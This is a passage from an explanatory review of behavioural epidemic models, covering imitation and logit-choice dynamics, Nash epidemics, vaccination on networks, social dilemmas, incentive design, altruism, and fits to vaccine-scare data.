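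Hayashi and Eisenberg (2015), in *Effects of Adaptive Protective Behavior on the Dynamics of Sexually Transmitted Infections*, use such a matrix with an error probability of 3%. Each strategy in their SIS model specifies whether a person wants protected sex when healthy and when infected. Partners whose preferences differ do not have sex. At the start of the simulations, no healthy person wants protection, but the preference for it appears and spreads among healthy people once prevalence rises. At an R0 of 3.5, the first outbreak is so large that nearly all healthy people take up protection and the disease dies out. Protection can then persist after the disease is gone, because anyone who refuses it finds few willing partners.

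Sustained oscillations also occur in these simulations, at an R0 of about 2.7 and between 3 and 3.5, as long as behaviour changes slowly. Many transmission rates have two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how many infected people are initially willing to use protection. A little randomness therefore doesn't rule out cycles or bistability. Both are easier to sustain here than in the basic SIS model, because protection becomes more rewarding as more partners want it.

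A mutation matrix needs care when payoffs are negative. For two behaviours and an error probability q, it adds the term

q[(1 − x) × payoff of normal behaviour − x × payoff of protective behaviour].

If both payoffs are negative, this term can push the frequency of a rare behaviour below zero instead of raising it. Hayashi and Eisenberg avoid the problem by using only positive payoffs. The simpler term η(1 − 2x) works with any payoffs.

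### Choosing with errors

In models with a logit rule, people do not copy anyone. They reconsider at a steady rate and choose the protective behaviour with a probability that depends on the payoff difference:

dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−σD)) − x.

The parameter σ is called rationality. At σ = 0 people choose either option with equal probability, and as σ grows they almost always choose the better one. If protection has a payoff 0.1 higher than the alternative, people choose it 52% of the time at σ = 1 and 80% of the time at σ = 14. These percentages depend on the unit of payoff, since doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling σ.

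Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin compare this rule with imitation in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*. Compliance in their model reduces transmission by a share x, so the disease dies out if x exceeds 1 − 1/R0. In their first example R0 is 1.67, which makes the required compliance 40%. Without disease, precautions lower a person's payoff by 0.2 to 0.3, depending on how many others comply. Under imitation, compliance would therefore shrink to zero and any remaining infection would grow again. Under the logit rule, the outcome depends on σ:

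| Rationality (σ) | Compliance | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.69 | 40% | 0% |
| 2.95 | 35% | 8% |
| 7.09 | 25% | 20% |
| Very high | Almost 0% | Almost 40% |

Below σ = 1.69, the disease-free state is stable. People choose almost at random, so enough of them take precautions to stop new cases from spreading. But this requires at least 40% of the population to keep taking precautions indefinitely, even though there is no disease. Just below the critical value, each of them would gain about 0.24 per unit of time by stopping.

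The result also holds only under narrow conditions. Without disease, precautions are the worse choice, so fewer than half of people take them. Precautions that block all transmission can therefore prevent an epidemic only if R0 is below 2, and those that block half of it only if R0 is below 1.33. The 50% figure depends on people having exactly two options. If they chose at random among three, only one of them protective, a third would protect themselves and the R0 limit for perfect precautions would be 1.5.

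Low rationality can also end oscillations. In the second example, R0 is 2.5 and the two behaviours have equal payoffs when 50% of people comply and 20% are infected. Imitation leads to lasting oscillations around an average prevalence of 27%. Under the logit rule, prevalence settles at 20% if σ is below 14.

The oscillations arise because precautions become more rewarding as others join in. Under imitation, the trace of the Jacobian at the equilibrium is −0.05 + 0.075, which is positive, so disturbances grow. Under the logit rule it is

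−0.05 + 0.075σ − 1.

The extra −1 arises because people choose afresh each time, so a temporary surge in compliance fades unless the payoffs support it. The result does not require people to be very irrational. At σ = 14, they choose the better option 94% of the time when its payoff is higher by 0.2. Maitra and colleagues proved the result only for payoffs that are exactly equal at 50% compliance, although small deviations should not matter much.

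Errors also weaken the prediction that prevalence stays at the threshold whatever the transmission rate. At a logit equilibrium, the payoff difference is ln(x/(1 − x))/σ, so it must rise for more people to comply. In an SIS version of the running example, where D = 40I − 2 and precautions block 80% of transmission, imitation holds prevalence at 5% as R0 increases from 1.2 to 3. Under logit choice, prevalence rises from 1.4% to 8.4% with σ = 1, but only from 4.6% to 5.4% with σ = 10.

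### Planning over the whole epidemic

People might also look ahead. In a Nash equilibrium of a whole epidemic, everyone plans their behaviour from start to finish and expects everyone else to do the same. *Understanding Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution for an SIR outbreak, where researchers previously had to compute the equilibrium numerically.

Let R_b be the number of people a case would infect in a fully susceptible population, given people's current behaviour. Distancing costs (R0 − R_b)² per infectious period, so small changes are almost free and large ones are expensive. An infection costs C. If a share S_f of the population is still susceptible at the end, the equilibrium is

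R0 − R_b = (C·S_f/2)·I.

People therefore distance in proportion to current prevalence and to the cost of infection, even though they take the whole future into account.

A comparison with short-sighted people explains this rule. Someone who knows they are susceptible and considers only the present risk would reduce their activity by C·I/2. Someone who looks ahead also considers that they may catch the disease later anyway. If a share S of the population is still susceptible, a susceptible person's chance of never being infected is S_f/S, so avoiding infection now saves only C·S_f/S on average. People in the model also do not know whether they have already had the disease, and the chance that they are still susceptible and can benefit from distancing is S. Multiplying the two cancels S and gives an expected saving of C·S_f.

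Foresight makes people less careful at first. Since the outbreak ends only after the population reaches herd immunity, the final susceptible fraction S_f is at most 1/R0. At the start of an outbreak with R0 = 4, people who look ahead distance at most a quarter as much as short-sighted people would at the same prevalence.

If infection is very costly, the peak and the total number of cases are approximately

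peak prevalence = 2R0(R0 − 1)/C

total infected = 1 − 1/R0 + 2R0²/C.

With R0 = 4, complete isolation costs 16 per infectious period. If an infection costs 100 times as much (C = 1,600), prevalence peaks at about 1.5% and 77% of people eventually catch the disease, compared with 40% and 98% without any behavioural response. Behaviour noticeably lowers the peak only once C reaches about 59, the cost of nearly four infectious periods of complete isolation, and clearly reduces total cases only once C reaches about 139.

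These results agree with imitation models on two points. First, the epidemic's peak is roughly inversely proportional to the harm of infection, just as the threshold prevalence in imitation models falls when infection is more harmful. Second, behaviour change can't keep total infections below the herd immunity threshold if people eventually relax.

People in the Nash equilibrium respond to current prevalence without delay, so distancing is strongest exactly at the peak and there is no second wave. The waves in imitation models therefore come from slow or delayed responses, not from self-interest as such. The absence of a threshold results from letting people distance slightly with little sacrifice, instead of making them choose between two fixed behaviours, and has little to do with foresight.

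Foresight matters most when a vaccine is on its way, since people distance more the sooner they expect it. Schnyder and colleagues give a rough criterion: the expected vaccine starts to matter when the wait is shorter than C/R0² infectious periods. In the example with C = 1,600, that is 100 periods, or almost two years for an infection that lasts a week. Imitators who compare only present payoffs would not respond to the prospect of a vaccine.

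Schnyder and colleagues suggest that officials could teach people the proportional rule, since following it requires no mathematics. People would still need the right constant, which depends on how the epidemic will end. For a very harmful disease, S_f is close to 1/R0, so the constant is about C/(2R0) and a rough forecast is enough.

The rule is less general when infectious people's behaviour also affects transmission. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* that distancing remains proportional to prevalence, but susceptible people have less incentive to distance when they have a smaller share of the control over transmission. If each side has half of the control, the infection cost must be twice as high to produce the same response. If infectious people have all of it, nobody distances. With equal control and high infection costs,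 the formula is guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium only if R0 is at most 3. For more contagious diseases, it is unclear what self-interested people would do when infection is very costly.

### Clusters of people who do not vaccinate

On a contact network, how much people's behaviour reduces transmission depends on who complies as well as how many do, whereas in a well-mixed population only the number matters. Suppose each person has ten contacts and a case infects 30% of those who are unvaccinated. If 70% of people are vaccinated at random, a case has three unvaccinated contacts on average and infects 0.9 people, so outbreaks die out. If unvaccinated people cluster so that five of their ten contacts are also unvaccinated, each case among them infects 1.5 people and the disease spreads, even with the same coverage.

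Copying creates such clusters. In *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012) simulated 5,000 people on three networks, one based on contact patterns in Vancouver. Some people chose the option with the higher payoff, given how many of their neighbours were unvaccinated. Others picked a neighbour and tended to copy that person's choice if it had a higher payoff, but sometimes copied a worse one.

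Imitation raised coverage when the cost of vaccination was low and lowered it when the cost was high. It never made the epidemic smaller, even where it raised coverage, and it made the epidemic larger at intermediate costs. Many of the extra vaccinations went to people whose neighbours were already vaccinated, while groups of unvaccinated people remained connected to one another. The effect was greatest when coverage was near the level needed for herd immunity.

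These results depend partly on how often imitators copied a worse choice. When they responded more strongly to payoffs, they rarely did so, and coverage approached the level among people who always chose the better option.

The effect of copying was strongest on the network where a few people had very many contacts. Such people have good reason to vaccinate, and their less connected neighbours copy them. The review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) describes what happens when people copy a different set of people from those they might infect. If numbers of contacts vary widely but everyone copies a similar number of others, vaccination falls and outbreaks grow, because the best-connected people no longer influence their less connected contacts. If everyone has a similar number of contacts but the number of people they copy varies widely, coverage is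 about the same as when both numbers are uniform, and small clusters of vaccinated people act as barriers to the disease.

Uneven contacts also make it easier for a disease to spread. *The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading* (2026) notes that the epidemic threshold can vanish on highly uneven networks. Suppose that 10% of people seek out contacts every day and the rest on one day in ten. A formula in *Game-theoretic modeling of collective decision-making during epidemics*, by Ye, Zino and colleagues, implies that the disease can then spread even if an average person would infect only 0.73 others. Precautions by the most active people therefore do much more to limit spread than the same precautions by others, and a single compliance level cannot represent this difference.

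### Social influence and fatigue

Ye and colleagues also use their network model to study how people influence one another's precautions. People follow the logit rule with a σ of 6 and have eight social contacts on average, while the disease spreads through a separate network of changing physical contacts. If a share s of someone's social contacts takes precautions, the payoff difference for that person is

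D = 2s − 1 + r(I) − c,

where r(I) is the perceived risk and c the cost of precautions.

In an SIS simulation based on gonorrhoea, c is 0.3 and r(I) is 3√I, which describes a cautious population. Someone with no protected contacts would be better off taking precautions only above a prevalence of about 19%, but most people in the simulation took precautions when prevalence was around 6%. At that level, the weekly probability of taking precautions is 3% for someone with no protected contacts, 40% for someone with two protected contacts out of eight, and 75% for someone with three. A few people who protect themselves by chance can therefore lead their neighbours to do the same, even when prevalence is well below 19%.

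The disease then died out. Social influence probably helped here too, since even with no disease left, someone whose contacts all take precautions has a 98.5% chance each week of continuing to take them. When perceived risk was proportional to prevalence (3I), infections and precautions oscillated instead. When people underestimated low risks (3I²), only some of them responded and the disease became endemic.

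Without social influence, infections in the population with proportional risk perception settled at an endemic level instead of oscillating. Social influence can also delay precautions, because the first people to take them stand out. In some simulations it led people to reject precautions together, which raised the peak in infections.

Ye and colleagues include fatigue in an SIR simulation of the 1918 flu. Each day of precautions adds to the burden of later days, by an amount that shrinks by 10% a day. If the burden is 0.1 on the first day, it reaches 0.57 after a week of precautions and 0.9 after three weeks. The threshold therefore depends on a person's history, and people may give up precautions while prevalence is still rising. With a temporary lockdown, the simulation produced three waves, the second by far the largest, as in the real pandemic. This is weak evidence for fatigue in particular,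 because other models in this literature produce repeated waves without it and the behavioural parameters were not estimated from data.

The model also suggests that ending restrictions slowly can be more effective than making them strict. Ye and colleagues compared two policies with about the same total effort. Both kept restrictions at their full level for three weeks, but one was milder and took six weeks to phase out, while the other was stricter and ended within about a week. The milder policy eliminated the disease, whereas the stricter one led to further waves and lockdowns.

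### Which predictions survive

The changes affect the main predictions of imitation models differently:

| Change | Prevalence stays at the threshold | People respond late | Waves or cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Almost, if random switching is rare | Yes, but a long quiet period no longer matters | Weaker, but still possible |
| Logit choice | Only if people make few errors | Less, since they need no examples | Can end if rationality is low enough |
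| Planning ahead | No, but the peak still depends on costs | No | One wave |
| Networks with social influence | No, local behaviour matters too | Earlier or later | Possible |

The most robust prediction is that infections fall when precautions become less burdensome or the disease seems more harmful, at least while people believe that precautions work. The least robust is the length of the initial delay, which in the pure replicator equation can depend on a minority smaller than one person. Whether infections come in waves depends not only on payoffs but also on how people learn and whom they follow.

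## Individual choices and the collective outcome

In most of these models, people weigh a precaution against their own risk of infection, whether they imitate, experiment or plan ahead. They do not count the infections it prevents in others, so they end up with less protection than would be best for everyone.

The social optimum is the behaviour that gives the highest average payoff. *Nash epidemics* (2024) notes that reaching it takes coordination, whereas people who each maximise their own payoff end up at a Nash equilibrium.

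Consider an SIS disease with an R0 of 2.5. Healthy people can stay at home, which costs c and removes their risk, or go out, which has a payoff of −5cI. The threshold prevalence is then 20%. The long-run outcomes at different levels of compliance are:

| Healthy people who stay at home | Prevalence | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | −3c |
| 50% (imitation) | 20% | −c |
| 60% (social optimum) | 0% | −0.6c |
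| 100% | 0% | −c |

Ten percentage points more compliance would eliminate the disease and cut the average burden by 40%. But at the imitation equilibrium, one more person would gain nothing by staying at home, because both behaviours have the same payoff. In the long run, the benefit to others is four times the burden of staying at home for that person. Imitation also leaves people no better off than if everyone stayed at home permanently, much as voluntary choice in the smallpox game cancels the benefit of other people's vaccination. The optimum would not last if people imitated one another, because they drop their precautions when there is no disease.

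### When the two interests conflict

Traulsen, Levin and Saad-Roy (2023), in *Individual costs and societal benefits of interventions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, hold prevalence fixed and ask when individual and collective interests differ. In one of their examples, a person's relative risk is 3 if neither the person nor their contacts take precautions, 2.5 if only the person does, 1.1 if only the contacts do, and 1 if everyone does. When nobody else takes precautions, a person who does lowers their own risk by 0.5 and their contacts' risk by 1.9.

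Suppose that precautions cost 1, an infection costs 100, and the risk of infection is the relative risk times prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the payoffs are:

| | Contacts behave normally | Contacts take precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal behaviour** | −3 | −1.1 |
| **Precautions** | −3.5 | −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because normal behaviour has the higher payoff whatever a person's contacts do, yet everyone would be better off if all took precautions (−2) than if all behaved normally (−3).

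At a prevalence of 4%, taking precautions has a higher payoff than not taking them if nobody else does (−11 against −12), but a lower payoff if everyone else does (−5 against −4.4). This is a snowdrift game, in which each person prefers to do the opposite of what everyone else does. Imitation leads to 62.5% compliance and an average payoff of −7.25, although universal compliance would give −5.

| Prevalence | Situation | Compliance under imitation | Better for everyone |
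|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | No dilemma | None | No precautions |
| 0.5–2% | Prisoner's dilemma | None | Universal precautions |
| 2–10% | Snowdrift game | Rises from 0% to 100% | Universal precautions |
| Above 10% | No dilemma | Universal | Universal precautions |

The lowest boundary is a prevalence of 0.5%, where the average payoff is −1.5 whether everyone complies or no one does. At that prevalence, the average payoff rises to −1.45 if half of the people comply. Some compliance is better than none from a prevalence of about 0.42%.

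A more serious limitation, which Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge, is that their model holds prevalence fixed. When a disease is rare but spreading, one infection can start a long chain of others that a payoff based on current prevalence leaves out. The claim that there is no dilemma at low prevalence is therefore least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when precautions might prevent the most infections.

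The type of dilemma also depends on whom a precaution protects. A vaccine that only stops people from infecting others creates a prisoner's dilemma if its benefit to the population outweighs its cost, but one that protects only its recipient creates no dilemma. Better masks protect both the wearer and others. Traulsen and colleagues used aerosol measurements to estimate a relative risk of 0.104 between two people in surgical masks. If one of them switches to an FFP2 mask, that person's risk falls to 0.015 and the other's to 0.0097. Because the wearer gets nearly as much protection as the other person, any dilemma is usually a snowdrift game, and a prisoner's dilemma arises only in a narrow range of costs.

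People with low costs of distancing may protect those with high costs. In an example with two people, distancing costs one of them 0.9 and the other 0.5, and only the second distances. Traulsen and colleagues describe such outcomes as apparently unfair. Here, however, the person who distances benefits more. Their payoff rises from −1.0 to −0.7, while the other person's rises from −1.0 to −0.9.

### More options, and a better one that backfires

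People usually have more than one way to protect themselves. In *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, Glaubitz and Fu (2024) model an SIR outbreak in which susceptible people choose to distance, wear masks or live normally. Distancing removes all risk of infection, and masks remove part of it. They find that compliance with each measure depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the current prevalence of infection.

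In several of their simulations, an infection costs 10, distancing costs 2 and a mask costs 1. Their formulas then give:

| Exposure blocked by masks | Masks are the best choice | Distancing is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Between 1.2% and 10.5% prevalence | Above 10.5% |
| 60% | Between 1.9% and 2.6% | Above 2.6% |
| 50% | Never | Above 2.2% |

A mask half as burdensome as distancing must block about 53% of exposures before anyone prefers it to both alternatives. Making a weak mask more effective may achieve more than making it slightly less burdensome.

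Glaubitz and Fu also report that once people have switched from distancing to masks, they do not go back. This is plausible within one outbreak, because later waves tend to be smaller. It does not hold in general, because distancing in their model becomes the best choice again whenever prevalence is high enough, which could happen with a more transmissible variant.

A cheap precaution can help or harm the population, depending on what it replaces. *Braess's Paradox in Epidemic Game* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2013) models people who choose each season between a perfect vaccine, a cheaper form of self-protection that sometimes fails, and doing nothing. After each season, they compare outcomes with a neighbour and may copy that neighbour's choice. When people were arranged on a grid, raising the success rate of self-protection from about 30% to 40% made the epidemic larger and lowered the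 total payoff. The title refers to a paradox in road traffic, where a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

Making self-protection more effective can increase infections, even in a well-mixed population. Suppose that R0 is 2.5, an infection costs 1, vaccination costs 0.5 and self-protection costs 0.1, and that people compare average payoffs. When the success rate of self-protection is below 20%, nobody uses it, about 45% vaccinate and 28% catch the disease. At a success rate of 35%, only 4% vaccinate, everyone else relies on self-protection, and 38% catch the disease. Once nobody vaccinates, further improvements in self-protection reduce infections, and at a success rate of 50%, 19% catch the disease.

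The average payoff in this example is −0.5 both before and after the epidemic grows, because as long as some people vaccinate, the other behaviours in use must have the same payoff as vaccination. Self-interest alone therefore explains the larger epidemic but not the lower payoff. In Zhang and colleagues' model, people compare single outcomes, and a very large difference makes them little more likely to switch than a large one, so behaviours with different average payoffs can coexist.

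### How much voluntary vaccination costs society

Srivastav and colleagues measure the gap between voluntary behaviour and the social optimum with what they call the social efficiency deficit. At each moment, the burden on society is

Q = C_I × new infections + C_V × new vaccinations,

where C_I and C_V are the costs of an infection and a vaccination. They square Q and average it over time. The deficit is this average under imitation and exploration, minus the lowest average that a planner could achieve by controlling the vaccination rate directly.

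With the baseline values, an infection costs 1 and a vaccination costs 0.2. Without exploration, when everyone accepts the vaccine at half the maximum rate, the long-run burden is 0.0134 per unit of time. If people vaccinated 23% faster, the disease would die out and the burden would drop to 0.0069. The deficit is about 0.00013, which is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the units of cost. Squaring makes the gap look larger, since the planner reduces the burden by about half relative to the voluntary outcome but reduces the squared burden by about three quarters.

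Srivastav and colleagues then varied the parameters over wide ranges. Higher costs of infection and vaccination raised the deficit the most. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since doubling both costs quadruples the squared burden even if nobody changes their behaviour. Greater compliance among those who do not always accept the vaccine lowered the deficit the most. The deficit was largest at intermediate vaccination rates and durations of protection, when vaccination protects people who decline it, but not enough to make up for their refusal.

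Exploration reduced the deficit when compliance was low, but across the full range of parameters it tended weakly to increase it. The baseline equations may explain this difference. In them, the planner needs 61% of the maximum vaccination rate to eliminate the disease. Random switching moves a population that starts at 50% towards that target, but only adds unnecessary vaccinations if the population starts at 70%.

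### Changing the payoff difference

Policies can close the gap by changing what people gain or lose from precautions. In the SIS example at the start of this section, a subsidy s for staying at home changes the payoff difference to

5cI − c + s.

A subsidy of half the cost of staying at home lowers the threshold, and so long-run prevalence, from 20% to 10%, while compliance rises from 50% to 56%. A fine of the same size for going out would have the same effect on behaviour, but the money would come from the 44% who go out instead of the public budget. To eliminate the disease, the subsidy would have to cover the full cost for as long as the disease could return, because people have no other reason to stay at home when there is no infection.

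Paid sick leave works in the same way but goes to infected people. In the Israeli surveys, far more people intended to quarantine if the state compensated them, which suggests that paid leave could lead more people to isolate. Its timing may also matter. In *To isolate or not to isolate*, infected people weigh the burden of infecting others against the inconvenience of isolation. Few isolate at the start, when cases and deaths are low, and people's initial willingness to isolate determines the height and timing of the peak. Support that begins only after hospitals fill up would miss the period when people are least inclined to isolate without it.

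Information campaigns change the perceived risk instead of the cost. They are cheaper, but they depend on trust and can backfire when they exaggerate how easily a disease spreads. *Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics* (2024) models a planner who chooses how reliable its signals to the public are. The signals that minimise infections can be so unreliable that people might learn to ignore them. Penalising unreliable signals made them more truthful and increased infections only slightly. Giving up some short-term influence to keep people's trust is probably worthwhile, since a planner who loses that trust cannot rely on signals in the next wave.

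Mandates remove an option or penalise it, and they can reach the social optimum only if the planner sets them well. *Mean Field Game Approach to Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions in a Social Structure model* (2024) compares voluntary behaviour with optimal and naive restrictions. The naive restrictions limited contacts so much that the population did not reach herd immunity, and a second wave followed. This counts against strict restrictions only if no vaccine is coming. A mandate for one measure can also reduce voluntary use of another. In Saad-Roy and Traulsen's mask model, compliance fell until infections returned to their previous level.

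Governments may also have interests of their own. The editorial *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology* describes a model by Magli and colleagues, based on the first wave of COVID-19, in which politicians weigh electoral consequences against health and therefore act late. Comparing voluntary behaviour with a perfect planner overstates what real mandates can achieve.

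### Rewards that follow the epidemic

A fixed subsidy may be too low during a wave and needlessly high afterwards. Martins, Certório and La (2023), in *Epidemic population games and evolutionary dynamics*, design rewards that adjust continuously. People in their SIRS model choose among several behaviours, and the safer ones are more burdensome. A planner first calculates the lowest endemic infection level that its long-run budget allows, then has to guide the population to that level.

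The reward for each behaviour has a fixed part and a part that depends on the behaviour's transmission rate. When people drift towards riskier behaviour, the planner shifts rewards towards safer choices, also taking current infection and immunity into account. Martins and colleagues prove that the epidemic then approaches the target from any starting point with some infection. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases over time, and this function also gives an upper limit on prevalence at any time. The planner does not need to know exactly how people make decisions, as long as their decision rule meets certain conditions.

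Park, Certorio and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics*, extend the method to people who make errors when choosing, as under the logit rule. In their example, infections last ten days and immunity lasts 200 days. A case infects 1.9 people if everyone behaves normally and 1.5 if everyone takes precautions. Precautions cost about 0.2 per day, and the planner can spend 0.15 per person. When the planner pays 0.287 to each person who takes precautions, 52% of people take them and prevalence settles at 1.9%.

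The reward exceeds the cost of precautions but hardly changes the endemic level. Without it, the same equations give 45% compliance and a prevalence of 1.99%, compared with 1.95% with the reward. People in this example choose almost at random, and the precaution is so weak that even universal compliance would lower prevalence only to 1.6%. The design is more useful for controlling the path to equilibrium. In simulations, adjusting the rewards faster reduced the overshoot in infections but temporarily increased spending. *Incentive Designs for Learning Agents to Stabilize Coupled Exogenous Systems* (Certório, Martins and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on how large the rewards can become at any moment.

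None of these guarantees covers the replicator equation. The original proof requires that a population stops changing only when everyone is using a best available behaviour. Park and colleagues point out that imitation violates this condition, since people cannot copy a behaviour that nobody uses, however large the reward. The proofs also require a property called δ-passivity, which roughly means that people's responses add no energy to an oscillation and settle down by themselves. According to Certório and colleagues, replicator dynamics lack this property. Rewards might still work well in a population of imitators, particularly if some people always experiment, but these theorems do not show it.

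### Can slight altruism suppress an epidemic?

People might also protect others because they care about them. *The theory of epidemics with altruism* (Lynch, Schnyder and colleagues, 2026) models an SIR epidemic in which healthy and infected people choose how much to reduce their social activity. Each person minimises their own costs plus χ times the costs of everyone else. People are selfish when χ = 0, and when χ = 1 they give every other person's costs the same weight as their own.

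The main example has an R0 of 3, and an infection costs five times as much as complete isolation for its duration. One person in 100,000 is infected when people become aware of the disease, and a vaccine arrives after 100 infectious periods. There are two Nash equilibria:

| | Indefinite suppression | Herd immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | Isolate strongly | Mostly behave normally |
| Healthy people | Behave normally | Distance moderately |
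| Result | Few infections | Most people catch the disease |
| Altruism required | χ of about 0.00001 or more | χ below about 0.07 |

Someone with χ = 0.00001 values their own life as much as the lives of 100,000 others. Even so, suppression can be an equilibrium, because infected people only need to reduce their activity to 1/R0, or a third, of its normal level to stop infections from growing. If only one person in 100,000 is infected, each infected person could be responsible for up to about 100,000 later infections, so even a tiny concern for each victim can add up to a strong motive to reduce activity.

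That reasoning works only if other infected people isolate too. Otherwise, most of the people one patient avoids infecting will catch the disease from somebody else. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* likewise finds that the average number of infections each isolating person prevents grows as more people isolate, and becomes very large near the point where epidemics can no longer spread. Isolation can therefore be worthwhile for slightly altruistic people in one equilibrium but pointless in the other.

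For values of χ between about 0.00001 and 0.07, both equilibria exist, and altruism does not determine which one a population reaches. Slight altruism can therefore sustain suppression but does not necessarily bring it about. Lynch and colleagues suggest that governments could use taxes or incentives to steer people towards the better equilibrium. Early information also helps, because more altruism is needed when more people are already infected. The University of Warwick's *You don’t need to be a saint to self-isolate* also emphasises this point.

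Infected people must also know that they are infected. If a share σ of cases develops symptoms, isolation by those people alone can stop the disease only if

σ ≥ 1 − 1/R0,

which is 67% for an R0 of 3 and 93% for a measles-like disease with an R0 of 15. Completely selfish people have the same effect as people without symptoms, since neither group isolates. If 80% of cases have symptoms and 80% of those patients are altruistic, only 64% isolate, which is not enough at an R0 of 3. Testing can raise the share who know.

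The model assumes that people mix at random, know the state of the epidemic and foresee its whole course. Sun also questioned its cost function, in which each further reduction in contacts is harder than the last. In *Reply to Sun*, Schnyder, Lynch and colleagues (2026) answer that this is more realistic than a constant cost, and that the equilibrium should hold for other cost functions as long as people can reduce their contacts to about 1/R0 of their usual level. This is hard for very contagious diseases. With an R0 of 15, patients would have to give up more than 93% of their contacts, which may be impossible for someone who shares a small home or needs care.

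Altruism improves the collective outcome in some models and can worsen it in others. Earlier, Eksin and colleagues found that a little empathy among sick people can avert outbreaks on a network. In *Individual Altruism Cannot Overcome Congestion Effects in a Global Pandemic Game* (2021), people choose where to live during a pandemic, and partial altruism can make the outcome worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

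It is also unclear how imitators would reach the suppression equilibrium. People who copied whoever seemed better off would copy patients who went out, unless they also considered the harm those patients did to others.

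## Tests against epidemic and behavioural data

The predictions so far come from equations and simulations. To test them, researchers need records of infections and, ideally, of what people did at the time. Even a close match with these records may show only that behaviour changed during an epidemic, or that people responded to the level of infection. Both can happen without people copying others who were better off.

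For a long time, modellers rarely used data to set or check the behavioural part of their models. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) cites a review of studies from 2010 to 2015 in which only about 15% did so. COVID-19 brought far more data, but researchers have used them more to fit models than to test forecasts. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues) cites a 2024 review of COVID-19 models that generate behaviour internally, in which 68% of studies fitted their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened.

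### Two vaccine scares in England and Wales

Bauch and Bhattacharyya tested an imitation model on the whooping cough vaccine scare of the 1970s and the MMR scare of the 1990s. In both cases, vaccine uptake fell for several years and then recovered. Parents in the model copy one another, and the difference in payoff between vaccinating and not vaccinating depends on the level of infection and on how dangerous the vaccine seems.

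Bauch and Bhattacharyya took the scare as given and imposed a curve for perceived vaccine risk, which rises from its normal level, may stay high, and then returns to normal. They tried five shapes. In the simplest, perceived risk jumps at once and then declines steadily. The most flexible has a gradual rise, a plateau and a gradual decline, and needs five fitted numbers instead of three.

They combined each curve with four models of behaviour: one with both imitation and a response to infections, one with imitation only, one with the response only, and one with neither, in which uptake depends on the risk curve alone. This gave 20 candidates. To compare them, they used the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

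AICc = 2k − 2 ln L + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. The last term increases the penalty for extra parameters when data are scarce. With 15 yearly figures, going from five parameters to six adds 5.8 to the score, so the sixth is worth including only if it reduces the squared errors by about a third.

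Bauch and Bhattacharyya made four comparisons, two for each scare, first using recorded cases as the measure of infection and then using infections simulated by an SIR model. The full model beat most of its rivals, but in three of the four comparisons the model with neither imitation nor a response to infections scored better than it did when combined with the most flexible curve. In the fourth, the MMR scare with simulated infections, the full model with the simplest curve had the best score of all 20 candidates.

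They point out that a risk curve with enough free parameters can always win such a comparison, so they don't treat the result as a choice of the best model. This is reasonable, but it also limits what the full model's successes prove. Nobody knows how perceived risk changed, so a gradual rise in fear remains an alternative explanation to imitation.

The models' failures to fit the data are more informative than their successes. In simulations where parents responded to infections without imitating one another, vaccine uptake changed too abruptly. Real uptake must therefore have had some inertia, which could come from imitation, but also from habit or a long memory. For MMR, Bauch and Bhattacharyya also had to add a delay, estimated at 1.2 years, because many parents postponed vaccination instead of refusing it.

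The best evidence that parents responded to the disease comes from small changes in vaccine uptake. Whooping cough peaked twice between 1982 and 1987, and uptake surged shortly after each peak. The model reproduces both surges, which a smooth risk curve would not, but its surges are too large and the first comes a year early.

A model with many parameters might fit any series of numbers. To check for this, Bauch and Bhattacharyya fitted their model to random series (correlated white noise) instead of the MMR data, and it fitted them less well than the real data. This rules out the most extreme kind of overfitting, but the test is not demanding. In the imposed curve, fear already rises and falls, which suits data with one long dip. Other series with a single dip and recovery would have been harder to tell apart from the real one.

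Bauch and Bhattacharyya estimate that the perceived risk of vaccination rose 27-fold in the whooping cough scare and about fourfold in the MMR scare. In the model, the level of infection at which vaccination becomes worthwhile rose by the same factors. These estimates partly compensate for other errors in the model. For example, the model overestimates the first whooping cough epidemic, which should increase vaccination, but Bauch and Bhattacharyya note that a larger jump in perceived risk can cancel this effect.

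### When the forecasts became useful

Bauch and Bhattacharyya also fitted the model to the early years of each scare and compared its predictions with later data. For whooping cough, forecasts based on data up to 1977 were widely scattered and inaccurate. Adding data from 1978, the year of the first large epidemic, made the forecasts fairly accurate for both uptake and cases until 1988. In 1978, nobody could have known from the uptake figures alone whether the decline was over.

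For the MMR scare, useful forecasts were possible only from 2005, after uptake had clearly begun to recover. Measles cases were few and irregular for most of the scare, and an SIR model handles such data poorly because it leaves out chance.

Predicting ten years ahead is a stronger result than fitting a curve afterwards, but these forecasts were reconstructed decades later. They also assume that perceived risk jumps once and then declines in a straight line, which a second newspaper campaign or a new study could have made false. The forecasts therefore support the combination of imitation, a response to infections and a steady decline in perceived risk, but they don't show how much each contributes.

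### Swine flu in Italy

The 2009 influenza pandemic provides a test on a much shorter time scale. In Italy, reported flu-like illness grew slowly from mid-September to mid-October and then much faster. Schools stayed open throughout, and less than 1.5% of the population was vaccinated during the pandemic. Poletti and colleagues attribute the change to people being cautious at first and relaxing later.

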